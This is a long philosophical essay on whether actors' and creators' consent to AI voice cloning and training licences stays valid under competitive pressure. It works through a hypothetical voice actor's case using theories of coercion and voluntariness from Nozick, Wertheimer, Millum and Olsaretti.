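# Competitive pressure and the validity of consent to AI training and likeness licensing

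## What creators are asked to agree to, and when consent counts

Generative AI systems learn to produce text, pictures, music and speech from very large collections of existing work. Much of that work comes from people who earn their living from it, including authors, illustrators, musicians, actors and voice artists. Developers gathered most of it from the internet without asking. Some companies now ask for permission, either to copy a person, by building a digital version of an actor's voice or face and having it perform, or to train a model on what a person has made.

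Requests to license work or a likeness for AI seldom go to only one creator. An actor who gets an offer usually knows that colleagues have had it too. Once enough of them have accepted, an actor who refuses can lose work while doing little to keep the technology away. Ethicists, economists and lawyers disagree about whether consent given in that position is valid.

### The two licences

A digital replica is a digital copy of a real person's voice or likeness. *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), from SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and other media performers, applies the term to both voices and faces. The union's guidance for video games, *A.I. for Interactive* (2024), adds that a replica can generate material the performer never recorded. An actor who licenses a replica, rather than recording a single advertisement, sells a means of making more advertisements, including lines that nobody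 had written when the actor signed. For example, brands use Narrativ, an online marketplace described in SAG-AFTRA's *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads*, to make audio advertisements with the licensed voices of union members.

The voice actor Sarah Elmaleh, whose remarks appear in Futurism's *Sharing Their Voice*, pointed out that actors who license a replica also give up some control over what is said in their voice. In a recording booth, an actor can refuse to read a line, and then nobody can use it. With a replica, the actor isn't there to refuse, so any control the actor keeps has to be in the contract. The union's film and television agreement, for example, lets the studio own the replica but requires fresh consent for each new project.

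A training licence is permission, usually paid, to use works or recordings to train an AI model. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, describe it as a single yes or no with little control afterwards. Once a developer has trained the model, the creator cannot directly control where people use it, for how long, or what they make with it. The developer can also train a second model on the first one's output, without needing the original work. A contract can set limits, but the creator has to trust the developer to keep to them indefinitely. Hutiri and colleagues work at Sony AI and propose a finer-grained system of permissions, so they have some stake in finding the present choice too coarse.

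The person who signs a training licence is often not the person who did the work. A music track may involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and a sampled artist, and a company may now own the rights. Training and likeness licences can also cover the same material. A developer can use an hour of clean speech to build a replica of the speaker, or to train a general speech model along with recordings from thousands of other people.

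General models can produce synthetic performers, which are AI-generated performers not copied from any particular person. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) excludes characters with a live actor's voice from the definition and classifies characters made to resemble an actual performer as replicas. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actor" reported in 2025 to be looking for an agent. SAG-AFTRA (2025) objected that the program behind the character was trained on the work of countless professionals without permission or payment.

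An audience might not notice whether it is watching a replica or a synthetic performer. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, told TheWrap, for *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, that the two differ very little in what they can do. The main difference, he said, is that a replica is based on a performer who has a claim to payment and a say over its use. A producer who switches to a synthetic performer no longer needs any one actor's signature.

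### What consent does

A surgeon who cuts open a competent patient commits assault unless the patient has given permission. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, a chapter on bioethics, use this case to show that a consenting patient waives a right against the surgeon, which makes an otherwise forbidden act permissible. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes consent as releasing someone from a duty. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called the effect of consent "moral magic". The same reasoning applies to replicas. A company wrongs an actor if it puts their cloned voice in an advertisement without asking, but not if the actor has agreed.

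Valid consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. If the consent is invalid, the act still wrongs them, even if they signed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual three conditions for validity, which are that the person must be competent to decide, be adequately informed, and agree voluntarily. DeGrazia and Millum count five elements, but only because they split information into disclosure and understanding and list the act of agreeing separately.

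Working adults rarely lack the competence to consent, meaning the ability to weigh a decision against their own values, but they are often poorly informed about what they are agreeing to. The voice actors interviewed for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) described contracts with vague wording about AI, unexpected replication clauses, and "no-AI" clauses that did not work. They considered auditions especially risky because a supposed client can collect voice samples and disappear. Some people say they never agreed to cloning at all. Two voice actors, Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the startup Lovo on that ground, one of several such cases in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026).

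Better contracts would fix most of these problems, but not competitive pressure, which concerns whether consent is voluntary. A competent creator can read and understand every clause and still sign only because everyone else has. DeGrazia and Millum call consent voluntary when a person gives it intentionally and free of another party's illegitimate control. A threat is the most obvious example of such control. It is much less clear whether colleagues' choices, or a company's use of those choices, can ever amount to it.

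### A roster of ten

In a hypothetical case, Ruth is one of ten voice actors on the roster of a small agency that supplies narration for training videos and advertisements. The agency offers all ten the same cloning licence, which lets the agency build a replica of the actor's voice and sell clients new recordings made with it. The actor receives a fee for each recording. Eight of Ruth's colleagues have signed.

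Nobody is threatening Ruth, and her agency means it when it says she can stay on the roster whatever she decides. But clients now expect a voice clone, because they have got used to changing a line in the evening and having the new recording within minutes. Ruth's live bookings are falling. She would rather not have a copy of her voice used without her, but she is thinking of signing.

Ruth's trouble comes from what clients want now that eight replicas are available. The details of her case rule out some simpler explanations. The terms are clear, so she is not misinformed. The fee is ordinary, so this is not what bioethicists call undue inducement, where an attractive offer leads someone to ignore the risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a patient whose own doctor invites him into a study and who fears worse care if he declines. When that fear is well founded, the usual practice is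 to treat the consent as invalid, even though the doctor has threatened nothing. Given the agency's assurance, Ruth has no such reason to fear it.

Her position is realistic. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026), a survey sponsored by the foundation of the National Association of Voice Actors, drew 1,379 responses in January and February 2026. According to BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026), a secondary report of the association's figures, 21 per cent of voice actors said they had lost work to AI in the past year, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. Nearly a third had received a request to license their voice for AI use, often for a one-time fee. NAVA recruited largely through social media and voice-over groups, and actors with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession. They do show that hundreds of actors have received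 offers like Ruth's.

### How colleagues' signatures raise the cost of refusing

The eight signatures can hurt Ruth in three ways, and the differences matter because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Inference depends on what clients believe. A client can see that Ruth has no clone but not why, and may guess that her voice copies badly or that she is difficult about revisions. When one actor in ten had a clone, a client could infer nothing from the lack of one. Now that eight in ten have one, a client may start to wonder about the other two. Ruth can lose the booking even if the client's guess is wrong.

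Ruth can also be replaced without anyone having an opinion about her. The agency can fill her old jobs with her colleagues' replicas, or with a synthetic voice built from their recordings, and a client who finds the result good enough stops calling. NAVA's survey listed ways an actor might find out they had been replaced, including a client explaining that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper, and work stopping with little or no notice.

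Ruth's loss of bargaining power affects her terms more than her bookings. When the agency had no replicas to sell, it needed most of its roster to agree, and she might have got a higher fee or a veto over political advertisements. Now that the catalogue has eight voices, a ninth adds little, so the agency can hand her the standard form and wait for her answer.

The effect of signing depends on the source of the pressure. If the pressure comes from inference, signing removes it, because Ruth no longer stands out. If it comes from substitution, her live sessions do not come back, but she gets a share of the money from what replaced them. If she has lost bargaining power, signing locks in the weaker terms and leaves the tenth actor in a worse position than Ruth was. In practice, the three kinds of pressure mix. The *V.O.I.C.E* study reports fears among actors and labour advocates that even consensual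 cloning would devalue human work, reduce future jobs and shift power to studios and platforms. These fears are evidence of what people in the trade expect, but they do not measure how large any of the effects is.

### Valid, fair, enforceable

People who argue about cases like Ruth's often fail to distinguish whether her consent is valid, whether the deal is fair, and whether the law should enforce it.

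Whether consent is valid and whether the deal is fair are separate questions. DeGrazia and Millum imagine researchers who want to infect healthy volunteers with malaria to test a drug. Such studies usually pay several thousand pounds, but this one recruits where unemployment is high, and the recruiter expects £500 to be enough. They argue that if this is wrong, it is because it exploits the volunteers, taking advantage of their vulnerability to get an unfair division of benefits and burdens. It does not follow that the volunteers failed to consent. A good deal does not guarantee valid consent either. A patient whom a doctor tricks into a beneficial operation has not validly consented to it, and nor has the victim of a robber who leaves a generous payment for the wallet. Ruth's signature therefore does not establish that her fee is fair, nor would a disgraceful fee establish that her signature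 is void. Whether signing is wise is a further question, since people can validly consent to things they will regret.

In DeGrazia and Millum's view, a government may ban exploitative wage offers and set a minimum wage even where the low wage harms nobody, and such a rule does not depend on showing that the workers' consent was invalid. Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some moral duties, such as the duty not to lie to one's friends, are seldom fit for legal enforcement. A court might therefore uphold a licence obtained in a morally doubtful way because judges cannot examine all the pressures behind each agreement.

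The law also treats consent differently depending on the context. Someone who has contracted to sell a car cannot withdraw consent, and commercial law mostly does not require a seller to disclose everything relevant or check that the buyer has understood it. A patient, by contrast, can withdraw from treatment at any time. A cloning licence looks like a sale, but it lets someone else use a person's own voice long after the signing. It is unclear whether the rules for sales or those for medical treatment suit it better.

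### What a refusal is worth

Consent matters only where there is a right to waive. DeGrazia and Millum give the example of a researcher who takes notes on how people behave in a public place. People have no right against this, so the researcher doesn't need permission and may continue even if a passer-by objects. Likewise, a creator's refusal is binding only to the extent that the creator has a right against the use of their work or likeness.

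That right is fairly firm for likeness, though it varies by jurisdiction. In the United States, rights of publicity restrict the unauthorised commercial use of a person's likeness, but they differ by state, and NAVA's *Synthetic/AI Voices* advises actors without a union contract to check whether their state's version protects the voice. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act, which, if enacted, would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Denmark has already changed its copyright law to protect people against deepfakes of themselves.

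Copyright restricts copying, but American law excuses some copying as fair use, and US courts had not settled by November 2026 whether AI training qualifies (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Copyright also does not usually protect an artist's style. Even where the law supports a creator's refusal, the refusal may have no effect in practice. Hutiri and colleagues cite research that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset for training models on images and text.

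A novelist who turns down a training licence may therefore be turning down money for something the company can lawfully do anyway. One can still argue that the company wrongs the novelist, since a moral right does not depend on a court recognising it, but the refusal will not stop the copying. Ruth is better placed, because she may well be able to sue if she refuses and the agency clones her voice anyway. But her right covers only her own voice, so she has no say over a synthetic narrator that sounds like somebody else.

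## The view that competitive pressure leaves consent valid

On one view, Ruth's consent is valid because nobody has done anything wrong to get it. Philosophers who take this view accept that she is under pressure, perhaps severe. They argue that pressure invalidates consent only when someone applies it wrongfully, and that a rival does not wrong someone by winning their customers.

### Threats, offers and other people's rights

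The American philosopher Robert Nozick shaped the modern debate with his 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he held that one person coerces another by announcing a consequence that makes some action less attractive, so that the other avoids the action at least partly for that reason. The announcement is usually a threat, but an offer can have the same form. A robber who says "Your money or your life" is making a threat, while a drug company selling a life-saving medicine could make the same proposal as an offer.

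Unlike an offer, a threat makes people worse off if they refuse than they would be in the baseline, the situation against which we judge the proposal. The robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her life, whereas the patient would not normally get the medicine for free.

If Ruth refuses, she keeps her place on the roster and whatever live work clients still want. She would have had the same dwindling live work if the agency had signed her eight colleagues and never approached her. Because refusing leaves her no worse off than that baseline, the agency has made her an offer rather than a threat.

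Ruth could object that this comparison starts too late, since the harm occurred when her colleagues signed. Nozick (1974) argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act that way. He imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable everyone is, from A to Z. The two As marry each other, which leaves the Bs with one option fewer, and so on down to the two Zs, who can marry each other or stay single. Nozick says the Zs still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them had a right to choose as they did. He says the same of a worker who must take a job or starve.

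Ruth is near the end of such a line. Her colleagues are free to license their own voices and had no duty to her to refuse, and clients are free to book whomever they like.

Nozick's condition is harder to meet than it looks, however. He counts the last person's choice as voluntary if everyone who acted earlier did so voluntarily and within their rights. Suppose the agency tricked two of the eight into signing, or some of the synthetic voices competing with Ruth came from recordings that a developer had no right to copy. Part of the pressure on her would then come from wrongdoing, and Nozick gives no rule for how much wrongdoing makes the final choice involuntary. Anyone who relies on his argument has to show that the market for AI voices is mostly free of wrongdoing, or that the wrongdoing in it makes little difference to Ruth.

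### Wertheimer's two-part test

The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer turned this idea into a test in *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* (1983). He was writing about plea bargains, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. He argued that an agreement is involuntary only if one party is in some way compelled to agree and it is wrong for the other to compel them. Under this test, strong pressure alone does not make an agreement involuntary, because the pressure may not be wrongful.

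In one of his examples, a patient sues for $1,000,000 over alleged malpractice. The defendant offers $200,000 and threatens a long trial if the patient refuses. The patient might feel they have no choice, but the agreement is voluntary because the defendant is entitled to defend the case in court. Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* made the test more precise. For a proposal to be coercive, the proposer must threaten to leave the other person worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right, and the person must have no reasonable choice but to give in.

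If Ruth refuses, the agency proposes only to leave her on the roster. Unless she has a right to a certain number of bookings, that does not make her worse off than she ought to be. Her colleagues have proposed nothing to her, and a client who books a clone breaks no promise to her. On Wertheimer's view, the proposal isn't wrongful, so her consent is valid whether or not she has a reasonable alternative, and he would have to say the same if refusing meant losing her home.

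*Payment in challenge studies* applies the test to research in which doctors deliberately infect paid volunteers. It concludes that payment is not coercive, because it adds an option and leaves people free to decline. The argument fits Ruth less well, because the agency's deals with her colleagues left her worse off if she refused, and one volunteer's agreement does not normally do that to the next. Wertheimer could grant this and still say that making refusal worse for someone is not in itself a wrong.

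Some of the disagreement may be about the word "coercion". Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, distinguish coercion that undermines consent from a second kind, which offers can also involve. Someone could think that the market coerces Ruth in the second sense and that her consent is still valid.

### Blacklists and unpaid bills

The verdict changes if the agency threatens that, unless Ruth signs, it will tell every other agency in town she is unreliable. Ruth has a right not to be lied about, so the agency is proposing to make her worse off than she ought to be. If the blacklist would end her career, she has no reasonable choice and her consent is invalid. The blacklist differs from competition with the clones because the agency would be wronging her, even if she lost no more work.

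A wrongful threat is not enough by itself to invalidate consent. In the American case *Kaplan v. Kaplan*, a husband signed property over to his wife after she threatened to publicise his affairs. The court held that even if her threat was wrongful, the prospect of embarrassment had not controlled his will. The philosopher Michael Philips put a similar case to Wertheimer, in which a gallery owner threatens to destroy the journals and photographs of an artist's dead grandparents unless the artist exhibits only at that gallery for five years. Wertheimer replied that it would not be enough for the threat to be immoral, because a judge would also have to find that the artist was compelled to agree.

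The case is harder if the agency threatens to drop Ruth from the roster. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, gives the example of Flora, who tells her idle boyfriend Ivan to pay rent or she will leave him. Losing her might be worse for Ivan than a broken nose, but she is free to leave, so when he pays, his consent is valid. If the agency is equally free to stop representing Ruth, her consent is valid too. SAG-AFTRA itself accepts that producers may decline to hire performers who refuse a replica. But a right to do something may not include a right to threaten it. A blackmailer may be free to reveal a secret, yet many people think it is wrong to demand money for keeping quiet.

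Suppose instead that the agency owes Ruth £3,000 for finished work and says it will pay only once she signs. Judged by what the agency ought to do, this is a threat, because it should pay her whether or not she signs. If the agency never pays its debts, this could look like an offer, because she would not otherwise have expected the money. Her consent is invalid if she can't manage without the money for as long as it would take to sue.

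Contract law treats these cases in much the same way through the doctrine of duress, from which Wertheimer took his test. He quotes the *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, under which threats are not duress "unless they are wrongful", however strong the pressure. Economic duress covers threats to a person's money or business. A typical example is a threat to break an existing contract unless the other side accepts new terms. Ruth might therefore escape a licence she signed to get her £3,000, but probably not one she signed because clients had stopped calling.

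The law could still change. Wertheimer points out that judges have no ready list of wrongful threats and work out case by case what counts as one, partly from general moral principles. A court could find some ways of exploiting a falling market wrongful without giving up the two-part test.

### When the pressure comes from someone else

In the blacklist case, the agency both applies the pressure and receives the consent, whereas in Ruth's original case the pressure comes from clients and colleagues. Joseph Millum asks how pressure from a third party affects consent.

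In one of Millum's cases, a man threatens to beat a woman unless she gives $500 to a third person, who doesn't know about the threat. If she escapes and asks for the money back, the recipient ought to return it. Millum concludes that her consent was invalid, even though the recipient did nothing wrong. Valid consent requires the person with authority over a decision to make it herself, and here the man who threatened her made it for her.

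This reasoning doesn't invalidate Ruth's consent, because Millum applies it only to threats that are illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision. Legitimate pressure from a third party leaves consent valid even when it controls the decision. If clients and colleagues are within their rights, the agency's knowledge of how worried Ruth is doesn't invalidate her consent.

Knowledge of the pressure does matter if the pressure is illegitimate. Suppose a large client refuses to pay Ruth what it owes her until she lets the agency clone her voice, and she can't do without the money. Her consent to the agency is invalid. If the agency knows nothing about the threat, it does no wrong by using the clone, but once it finds out, it should delete the clone if she asks. A developer that had trained a general model on her recordings would find it harder to undo the damage.

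On Millum's view, an agency that knows beforehand must reach a "reasonable joint decision" with Ruth, giving her interests the same weight as its own. This sometimes allows the deal to go ahead. In another of his cases, a woman will be beaten unless she sells her bicycle for $100. The buyer needs a bicycle and cannot afford to give her the money for nothing, so he may buy it even though her consent is invalid. But if the agency could easily help Ruth collect the debt, it should do that instead of cloning her.

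Other philosophers think consent under third-party coercion can be valid, and they look more closely at the recipient.

- Kiener (2021) argues that coercion invalidates consent that someone obtained by it, but not consent that it merely motivated.
- Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, considers the consent valid if the recipient offers every option he has a duty to offer, and none that he has a duty to withhold because it reduces autonomy.
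- Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, points out that someone under threat can validly hire a bodyguard, and explains this by what each party was already entitled to.
- *Consenting Under Coercion* (2023) defends a middle position, on which such consent is partially valid.

These disagreements would affect Ruth only if some of the pressure on her were illegitimate.

An agency might also profit from the pressure, or have created it. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, compares two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach and then offers him a terrible job. The other finds the man there and makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks that both exploit him but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper prevents him from getting something better. An agency that merely profits from clients' demand for clones is like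 the second owner.

Zimmerman doesn't require the prevention to be wrongful. He is inclined to say that someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces the patients. If the rest of the world's supply had been destroyed by chance, charging the same price would only be exploitation. Intentions can also matter. A prosecutor who brings a weak charge to frighten a defendant into a plea bargain coerces him, but one who believes in the charge and thinks of the bargain later does not.

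Ruth's agency might have signed the eight actors because clients asked for clones, or it might have started with the actors least likely to object so that Ruth would have to follow. Wertheimer would care about this second plan only if part of it was wrongful, while Zimmerman might call it coercive even if every contract was lawful. But Zimmerman's account also requires that the agency itself be what prevents Ruth from getting her old bookings. If six other agencies were selling clones, she would have lost the work anyway, so more competition among agencies makes it harder to show that any one of them coerced her.

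### What a stricter test would cost

Defenders of this view also argue that a stricter test would invalidate too many agreements. Actors accept low rates because somebody else would take the job, and tenants sign expensive leases because other people want the flat. If this kind of competition invalidated consent, most employment contracts would be invalid, including many that nobody objects to. Judging coercion against what people would prefer has the same problem. A worker would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so the prospect of being fired for shirking would count as a coercive threat.

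Steel and Wendler (2022) make a related argument about medical trials in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*. The US Office for Human Research Protections had decided that some trials could not require participants to let researchers keep leftover samples for unrelated future studies, because it considered the requirement coercive when the trial might benefit the participant's health. Steel and Wendler disagree, because "essentially all voluntary agreements come with some conditions". Cancer patients have to come to the clinic at set times and accept scans, even if they have nowhere else to go for treatment.

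A producer who hires only actors willing to be cloned imposes a similar condition, since the actor also gives up something personal for uses that nobody can list in advance. Steel and Wendler's argument suggests that this alone does not make consent involuntary, but it doesn't show that the condition is acceptable. They agree that researchers may not require participants to wash the researchers' cars, and they defend storing samples because of its value to society, which is harder to claim for a catalogue of advertising voices.

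The argument from overreach is strongest against a test that covers every contract. A stricter test could apply only to rights over a person's voice and face, just as consent to medical treatment already has to meet a higher standard than consent to a car sale. Philosophers who say consent requires an acceptable alternative also would not invalidate consent to many ordinary jobs, because they ask whether refusing would leave someone below a decent standard rather than whether she would prefer another deal.

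Even a narrow test might hurt the people it is meant to help. If Ruth's consent is invalid, the agency may not sell her clone, and she loses the fees without getting her live bookings back. The test would void only the ninth and tenth licences, because the first eight signers faced much less pressure, even though their licences created the pressure on those who signed later.

Two points could soften this result. Duress normally makes a contract voidable, so the victim can choose whether to keep it. Ruth could then take the fees and cancel if the arrangement turned out badly. But an agency that expected late signers to cancel might pay them less or not approach them at all. Millum also thinks people may sometimes act on invalid consent when the victim prefers it. In one of his cases, a tattooist may tattoo a woman who will otherwise be beaten, if she wants him to.

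### The dispute over the baseline

Wertheimer's test depends entirely on how well off Ruth ought to be if she refuses. Nozick's 1969 essay uses an example to show the difficulty. A man who beats his slave every day promises one morning to skip the beating if the slave performs an unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and calling it an offer would treat the beatings as acceptable.

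The rules of Ruth's market are also in dispute, although nobody is beating her. The agency may clone a willing actor and sell the clone in competition with the others. Developers say that they may train synthetic voices on recordings they did not license. If these practices are the baseline, Ruth has lost nothing she was entitled to. Her supporters might say that she is entitled to earn a living from live work without being copied, and the test can't show that they are wrong. Wertheimer himself said that his theory is neutral about what counts as wrongful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he also accepted that several baselines are useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue.

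Zimmerman argues that if we must first decide whether the market is just, it becomes pointless to ask whether it coerces anyone, because by the time we can answer, "who would care?" He thinks that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, and that we should be able to recognise it without settling who has which rights.

An account of coercion can't easily leave out rights. An editor put two cases to Zimmerman. In the first, a man steals a worker's car and offers to return it if the worker does a chore for him. In the second, the man makes the same offer after taking back his own car, which the worker had stolen. The worker loses the car in both cases, but many people would call only the first offer coercive. Zimmerman admitted that he wasn't sure about the second. If rights make the difference, critics of Wertheimer also need to say which of Ruth's rights the clone market violates.

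### Consensual, beneficial and still exploitative

Wertheimer can hold this view without approving of the deal. He wrote in 1983 that plea bargains might be voluntary and that there could still be good reasons to abolish them, for instance if they weakened deterrence. He later argued that a deal can be consensual, leave both sides better off and still be exploitative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation also distinguishes harmful exploitation from mutually beneficial exploitation. Ruth may be better off with the licence than without it, and the agency may still take an unfair share of what her clone earns.

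This reply faces what philosophers call the nonworseness problem. If the agency may leave Ruth alone with her falling bookings, it is hard to see how offering her something she prefers can be worse. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* adds that people in many standard cases of exploitation give valid consent. If valid consent makes an act permissible, many of those cases may not be wrong. Wertheimer's defenders could answer that Ruth has waived only her right against the use of her voice, and can still complain about how the agency divides the money.

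They would then need a standard for a fair division. Wertheimer's 1996 book *Exploitation* used the price that a competitive market would produce. That standard would help Ruth against a monopoly agency, but not much against competition itself. Since a ninth voice adds so little to the catalogue, a very low fee could count as fair. The encyclopedia also describes structural exploitation, in which the rules of a system unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. If every agency in town pays the same low fee, Ruth's complaint may be against the rules that let them build the catalogue rather than against the agency that made her the offer.

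## The view that consent requires an acceptable alternative

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is non-voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, whoever or whatever took the alternatives away. Nozick, by contrast, thought that a worker who must take a job or starve still chooses voluntarily, as long as nobody has violated the worker's rights. *The free market, force and choice* (Olsaretti 2004) argues that libertarians wrongly assume that anyone with options chooses voluntarily, and that they overlook kinds of force other than coercion.

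She compares a man who hands over his money at gunpoint with a worker who sells his labour at any price to avoid severe hardship. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critical review, quotes her conclusion that both choices are non-voluntary because neither man has an acceptable alternative.

Under Wertheimer's test, Ruth's agency did not coerce her, because nobody had wronged her. Olsaretti holds that a choice can be involuntary even when nobody has done wrong. On her view, Ruth does not sign voluntarily if she signs because her colleagues and clients, all acting within their rights, have left her with nothing to live on.

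### Reasons, standards and beliefs

In *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), the philosopher Ben Colburn accepts most of this definition and tries to repair the rest. He retells two of Olsaretti's cases. Daisy is free to leave her city because nobody stops her, but she stays non-voluntarily because the city is surrounded by desert and she would die on the journey. Wendy lives behind a fence she cannot cross, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

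On this view, a lack of acceptable alternatives makes a choice non-voluntary only if it is the reason for the choice. Bornschein (2022) points out in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that a worker who would still take a dangerous job if she had decent alternatives takes it voluntarily, even if her actual alternative is starvation. Similarly, if two actors with the same empty bank account sign the same licence, one to avoid eviction and the other because she has always wanted a digital double, only the first signs non-voluntarily.

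This gives an odd result if the pressure has changed what someone wants. Suppose an actor hears for years that only performers with clones have a future, until she sincerely wants one. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that consent can be less than fully effective when unjust social pressure has formed the preference behind it, for example when people come to want what their society demands because pretending to want it is risky. But he also describes Holt, who has a child only to escape stigma and a partner's demands, then comes to value parenthood through the work of raising the child. Holt's consent to a second child is fully effective. An actor who dislikes her clone at first and changes her mind after working with it for a year is more like Holt.

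Olsaretti's standard for an acceptable alternative is objective. If it were subjective, a guest who considers champagne the only acceptable drink would drink it non-voluntarily. Her main example of an unacceptable option is one that leaves a person without a basic need, such as food or shelter. For Colburn, an option is unacceptable if it involves a loss that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear, including losses to people whose welfare that person treats as their own. He also judges each option on its own merits, so an enormous fee may make it irrational for Ruth to refuse without making refusal unacceptable.

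A person's beliefs about her options also matter. Colburn imagines two bank managers who each open the safe for an armed robber. Hilda does so because she thinks the gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily, even though the gun is empty and she could safely have refused. Grace thinks the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, even though the gun is loaded and refusing would have killed her. Olsaretti accepts that beliefs matter in this way in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to Colburn. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* applies similar reasoning to people whose circumstances have convinced them, perhaps wrongly, that they cannot abstain.

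If Ruth believes that nobody will ever book a live voice again and that she will lose her flat, she may sign non-voluntarily even if she is wrong and acceptable work still exists. The agency could tell her how many bookings its two unsigned actors are getting, which might correct her belief or confirm it.

Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about options that are unacceptable only on moral grounds. Someone who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond may feel they have no acceptable alternative to jumping in, but it would be strange to call the rescue non-voluntary. Colburn therefore counts an option as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser. In one example, Carlos takes a farm job with dangerous pesticides, and his only other way to avoid starving is to grow coca for the drug trade, which he thinks is wrong. Colburn accepts the awkward consequence that Carlos takes the job voluntarily.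 Olsaretti replies that the moral character of the options should count. They would probably also disagree about whether an actor accepts a cloning licence voluntarily if the only alternative is recording scam calls.

### A star, a voice actor and an extra

Suppose a studio offers three people the same licence in the same week. The licence covers their voice and face for ten years, and the studio pays a fee for each use.

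The first is a film star who owns his house. Two of his rivals have signed, and he might lose a role to one of their replicas. He still signs voluntarily, because the worst he faces is a year with little work.

The third is a background actor hired by the day. The studio will not let her work today unless she signs, her rent is due on Friday, and she has no other work this week. If she signs because she would otherwise lose her home, her choice is non-voluntary.

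Ruth is somewhere between them. Refusing is probably acceptable if she could keep her flat by teaching or taking office work, however much she would hate to leave her trade, but it is unacceptable if she couldn't. A more generous standard might treat the loss of a twenty-year career as unacceptable in itself. Olsaretti has not fully explained what makes an option unacceptable, so her definition does not settle Ruth's case.

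How soon the harm would come also matters. Colburn discusses a heavy drinker who quits because drinking will eventually kill him. His decision is probably voluntary, because one more drink is unlikely to be fatal. Competitive pressure often works the same way. Refusing the licence this week will not ruin Ruth, though refusing every licence for three years might, so by Colburn's reasoning she probably signs voluntarily as long as she can wait without being ruined. That could change if the offer closes on Friday and will not come back, because a single refusal could then end her career.

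The three verdicts depend more on savings and rent than on competition. The star faces competition too, but signs voluntarily. If all three had a guaranteed income that covered their basic needs, they would have an acceptable alternative to signing, even if every other performer in the country had signed. On this view, pressure from colleagues matters only when it threatens to push someone below a decent standard of living.

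In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that autonomous people partly shape their own lives, and that they need an adequate range of options, which means more than one tolerable alternative. He describes two people who lack this range. One is a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide only trivial things such as when to eat. The other is a woman on a desert island who is hunted by a wild animal and can think only about survival.

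An actor who can choose among five agencies that all use the same cloning licence has several options but little variety. But Raz is concerned with a whole life and does not claim that anyone is owed a particular career. Ruth's shortage of options might therefore be a reason to change her industry without invalidating her licence. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that protecting autonomy has a conservative side, which conflicts with markets that keep destroying old ways of working and with enthusiasm for new technology. This argument gives some support to performers who have already built their lives around live work.

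### The surgery objection

A patient agrees to surgery because her surgeon tells her that she will die within a day without it. Her choice is non-voluntary by Olsaretti's definition, yet hardly anyone thinks her consent is invalid. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* treats this case as a decisive counterexample to the idea that a lack of acceptable alternatives is enough to invalidate consent.

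The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version closer to a market transaction. A poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial, and some people say his consent is involuntary because none of his options are decent. But a rich patient may also have no decent alternative to a life-saving drug with terrible side effects, and it would be absurd to withhold the drug from her for that reason.

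One reply is that consent can be valid without being voluntary in Olsaretti's sense. She uses voluntariness mainly to decide when people should bear the consequences of their choices, which is a different question from whether a surgeon may operate. Colburn (2013) takes a similar position on assisted dying in *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions*. He argues that most decisions to die are non-voluntary, because people make them to escape pain or dependency, but he doesn't conclude that the law should forbid them, since that would take away even more of a person's control over her life. He would rather improve palliative care and social support, so that fewer people choose death because they have no acceptable alternative.

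This distinction may matter more for a licence than for an operation. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, note that consent can give access to something or create a binding commitment. The patient mostly gives access, and can change her mind until the anaesthetic, while the extra also binds herself for ten years. One could hold that the extra's signature permits the studio to scan her today, but that her agreement does not justify holding her to the remaining years.

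Bornschein points out that if courts refused to enforce any contract that someone signed for lack of an acceptable alternative, very poor people could hardly make binding contracts at all, and few lenders or business partners would deal with them. Even a good union contract could fail the test. If it requires a worker to pay union dues and she has no acceptable alternative to her job, then on this view she has not agreed to the dues voluntarily either.

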